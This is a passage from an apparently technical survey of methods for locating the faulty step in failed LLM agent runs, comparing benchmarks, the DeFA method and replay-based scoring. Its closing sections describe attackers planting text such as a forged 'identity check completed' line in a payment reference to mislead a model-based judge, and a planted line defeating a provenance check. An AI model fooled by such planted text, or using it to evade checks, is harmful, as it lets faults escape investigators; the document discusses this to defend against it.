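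Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark of 12,326 failed runs, replayed successful runs up to a chosen step, inserted one error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark kept only the runs that then failed. This is good evidence that the inserted error caused the failure, but a method's score on these runs is weaker evidence of how well it would find the errors that agents make on their own.

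Replay can also test whether a step contributed to a natural failure. A researcher restores the agent's environment to its state just before the step, changes the step and lets the agent continue. If the agent now succeeds much more often, the step affected the outcome, though it may not be the only cause. TrajAudit's annotators used this method to check their labels.

Many failed runs have no decisive step, meaning an action that makes the correct final state unreachable. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found one in only 66 (11%) of 596 failed τ-bench runs by one small model. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task, so the step labeled as decisive is where it gave up. Across other agents and benchmarks, the share of failed runs with a decisive step ranged from 0% to 87%.

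Replay also depends on restoring the state accurately. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each snapshot five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator, and recording it removed every difference. The final result was the same in all 24 states, so comparing only outcomes would have missed the problem. An investigator who replays a run should therefore repeat the original actions first and compare each result with the trace.

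### The first benchmarks

Three projects from 2025 provided the starting point for much of this work.

| Project | Data | What the labels record | First scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | 148 traces with 841 errors | Type and location of each error | 11% |
| Who&When | 184 failed runs | Responsible agent and decisive step | 25.5% and 8.8% for the step |
| MAST | 150 to over 1,600 traces | Which of 14 failure modes occurred | Not a test of locating steps |

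The traces in *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) come from agents that searched for information or repaired software, and they use a format based on OpenTelemetry. *TRAIL* reports that 575 of the 1,987 spans contained at least one error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to identify both an error's type and its location. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one error in 81% of 143 TRAIL traces, so a method that identifies only one step would miss many of the errors.

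Who&When covers multi-agent systems. Its two scores are for separate parts of the dataset, and the lower one, 8.8%, is worse than the 12% that Naagarajan and Streif got by always naming the last step as the one at fault.

MAST classifies failures but doesn't locate the step at fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say its developers derived its 14 failure modes from 150 traces, while *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives a total of more than 1,600 traces. MAST's developers found that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs", so a label alone is weak evidence of what caused a failure.

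Using newer models without changing the methods seems to have improved Who&When scores only modestly. When Deng and colleagues ran the benchmark's three original methods with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model from Z.ai, exact accuracy over the whole dataset was between 17.9% and 31.5%.

### Following the data with DeFA

DeFA improves on these scores by tracing how each step used the results of earlier ones. It would analyse the shop's run like this:

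1. A model shortens very long steps and works out rules for pairing related entries, such as a tool request and its result. A deterministic program applies the rules.
2. DeFA divides a long run into segments. In the next three steps, the model reads one segment in detail, together with summaries of the others.
3. The model links each step to the earlier content it used. Step 2 used the customer number from step 1, step 3 used the order number from step 2, and step 4 refunded that order.
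4. The model lists steps that may have broken the task's requirements. These could include step 4, which paid the wrong person, and step 1, which searched by name alone.
5. The model follows the links from each suspect to find where the error came from and what it affected. This gives the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4.
6. For each plausible cause, the model judges whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether the run would then have succeeded. It names one step, the responsible agent and the type of error.

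DeFA should identify step 1 as the step at fault here. But it never reruns the agent, so it still relies on a model's prediction of what would have happened.

Deng and colleagues compared eight methods, using the same model for all eight in each comparison. DeFA had the highest exact accuracy with each of the three models they tried, and its accuracy was highest with GLM-5.2. The table shows five of the methods with that model. "All-at-Once", one of Who&When's original methods, gives the model the whole run in one go. ErrorProbe and CockpitHAT are the strongest of the newer alternatives to DeFA.

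| Method | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Who&When Pro: exact step | Who&When Pro: within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 17.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Binary Search | 31.5% | 60.9% | 64.3% | 91.7% |
| ErrorProbe | 43.5% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 92.3% |
| CockpitHAT | 42.9% | 65.2% | 72.0% | 93.7% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeFA's exact accuracy was 48.9% on Who&When and 76.3% on a sample of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro. With Qwen3.8-Max, it was 50.0% on Who&When and 77.7% on the same Who&When Pro sample.

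DeFA's advantage is mostly in identifying the exact step at fault. On Who&When, All-at-Once came within three steps of it almost as often as DeFA did, so an investigator who plans to read the surrounding steps anyway gains much less from DeFA.

The links between steps account for much of DeFA's accuracy. Deng and colleagues had DeFA make its final judgement without the links that show how an error spread, but with the same list of suspects. Exact accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The full list of suspects contained the labelled step in 83.2% of runs. DeFA could not choose the right step in the other runs, and the rest of its errors came from choosing the wrong suspect.

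The step at fault is still hard to locate in long runs. On Who&When runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA identified the exact step only 17.2% of the time, though the other methods tested did worse.

### Answers that position and wording give away

A method can score well without understanding the run. In three sets of τ-bench failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, always naming the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, because the label usually marked the point where the agent gave up. They recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best such rule:

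```
lift = method's accuracy − accuracy of the best fixed position
```

On the set where the last-step rule scored 96%, a method with 90% accuracy would do 6 points worse than that rule. On Who&When, always choosing the best fixed position is right only 12% of the time in one part of the dataset and 16% in the other, so DeFA's 52.7% is good evidence that it uses what the steps contain.

A step's wording can also reveal an inserted error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scored each step using only that step's words. For two of the agent systems in the Who&When Pro benchmark, it found the inserted error in 95% and 100% of runs from the agent's written reasoning alone. Those two systems supply more than half of the benchmark's text runs.

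In one of these benchmarks, the written reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Xu and Gao trained judges on the benchmark's labels, and these judges learned to rely on this pattern and scored nearly 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points. The scores of untrained judges, including GPT-4.1, fell by at most 9 points.

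DeFA uses general models without training them on these labels, so it probably depends less on such cues. Its score of 80.3% on Who&When Pro is still weaker evidence of real debugging ability than its lower score on Who&When, because Who&When Pro uses inserted errors, which can differ from natural ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, a classifier that read one turn at a time found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural failures. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural failures. The inserted errors and natural failures also came from different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

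### Scoring a diagnosis by replay

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, avoid labels altogether and test whether a diagnosis works. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online retailer, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and stock. Each test has five steps:

1. A small model works on a task and fails. The researchers keep the run only if the model fails consistently.
2. The model under test reads the whole run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it must name one step and one replacement tool call.
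3. The software restores the environment by re-executing every earlier call, and checks that each result is identical to the recorded one.
4. The software executes the replacement, and the original agent continues alone. This happens five times.
5. The software repeats the process five times with the agent's original action. This control, or placebo, shows how often the agent would have recovered without help.

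The score, which Canale and Soulis call causal repair, is the difference between the two success rates:

```
causal repair = success with the replacement − success with the original action
```

The control matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the software restarted the agents at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

In one 44-step run, an agent paid compensation for late deliveries but sent the customer an incomplete e-mail, or the wrong one. The models proposed different repairs:

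| Proposed change | Success with the change | Success with the original action | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Changes at steps 34 and 43 both helped, so replay shows where someone could have fixed a run, which isn't always where the run first went wrong. In the shop's case, replacing step 4 with a refund on customer 12's order might also produce the right result, but the agent would make the same mistake with the next pair of customers who share a name. To find the cause, an investigator should test the earlier steps too.

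Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, followed by Kimi K3 and Gemini 4 Argon at +48.4. GPT-6 Astra scored +42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored +36.1. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, up from +32.3.

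GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step but only +28.1 when it had to choose the last one, so always choosing the last step is not a good shortcut here. Agreement between models was also an imperfect guide to the step at fault. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step more often than any other model, but came eighth on causal repair.

These results are better evidence of useful diagnosis than agreement with a label would be, but they come from one simulation, and 41 of the 62 failures came from a single small model. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model, perhaps because each contained several independent mistakes. The method also needs a system that can be safely restored, so the shop would have to replay its runs on a test copy. Repeating `issue_refund` on the real system could pay the customer again.

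A model that diagnoses failures well may be worse at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs live, with one chance to replace an irreversible action. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when diagnosing them afterward but +30.6 when intervening live. It tended to intervene early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

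All these studies measure models, so they don't show how much a trace helps a human developer. Measuring that would take a controlled experiment comparing how quickly and accurately developers diagnose the same failures with and without traces. For automated methods, Canale and Soulis cite some evidence from a benchmark called TraceElephant, where full execution traces improved attribution.

### How many of the failures concern security

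It is unclear how many of the labelled failures concern authorisation, identity or filtering, because the main datasets classify failures in other ways. TRAIL's categories cover reasoning, planning and system execution, while Who&When Pro's 18 error types cover areas such as perception, planning and coordination. A mistaken identity lookup could fall under several of these categories.

TRAIL's "Authentication Errors" category covers the web error codes 401 and 403, which a server sends when it refuses a request because it can't identify the user or because the user lacks permission. In both cases, a check stopped the call. If the shop's server wrongly returned a neighbour's order, it would normally report success, so the status code would not reveal the fault.

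ReplayRCA is closer to the Ana Silva example, because in 34 of its 62 failures the task included another customer with the same name. But Canale and Soulis warn that the shared name didn't necessarily cause those failures, so some of the 34 may not be identity errors.

*ATBench* (2026) has labels for unsafe runs, but all its runs are synthetic, and human annotators agreed on the type of failure only 67.3% of the time. Counts from security benchmarks can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that responses from outside services delivered the hostile text in 84.9% of successful attacks in one benchmark, but these responses were the route of attack in 84.6% of the labelled tasks, so the count is not evidence that they are especially dangerous.

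### Whether the scores apply to security faults

General attribution scores are a poor guide to how well a method would find security faults, partly because the methods look for the cause of a failed task. A run with an unauthorised read can still count as a success, as in τ-bench. Who&When Pro excludes such runs because it includes only errors that made the task fail. ReplayRCA's checker would also miss an unauthorised read, because it compares refunds, cancellations, stock and e-mails with the correct result.

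Replay could work for security faults with a different test of success. The shop could count a continuation as successful only if the agent completed the task and a deterministic rule check found no violation. If the rule check were the only condition, a model could "repair" any leak by ending the run before the agent did anything.

Attribution methods also select only from the steps in the trace, so they can't identify a missing check. In the earlier bank example, where the model requested customer 2's transactions for customer 1, DeFA could correctly identify that request as the decisive error, but it couldn't identify the missing authorisation check in `get_transactions`. Finding the missing check still requires a code audit or an enforcement test.

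The trace may also contain text from an attacker, which a model judging the trace will read. An attacker could put "Identity check completed for customer 2" in a payment reference to try to make the judge look elsewhere for the fault, or could put instructions for the judge there instead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that attackers can target model-based checks through prompt injection. It also describes a test of a simple check of where information came from. A single planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting a tool result only if it matched a call the agent had made solved the problem.

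DeFA could have a similar weakness. A model works out the rules for pairing requests with results partly from the format of the messages, so a forged result in a customer's message might look like a real one.

The benchmark results are weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed. In 33 of ReplayRCA's 62 failures, the customer's support ticket contained a false claim, and the models repaired these about as well as other failures in the same kind of task. But a false claim about a delivery is a much weaker test than text that an attacker wrote to mislead the judge. The trained judges in Xu and Gao's study lost up to 99 points because of added text that nobody had designed as an attack. This suggests that training a judge on benchmark labels could make it easier to fool.

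In a security investigation, it is best to first run deterministic rule checks that don't interpret free text, then use a model's answer about which step was at fault as a suggestion of where to start reading. If the model identifies a step, the investigator can repeat the run in a test system with that step changed.
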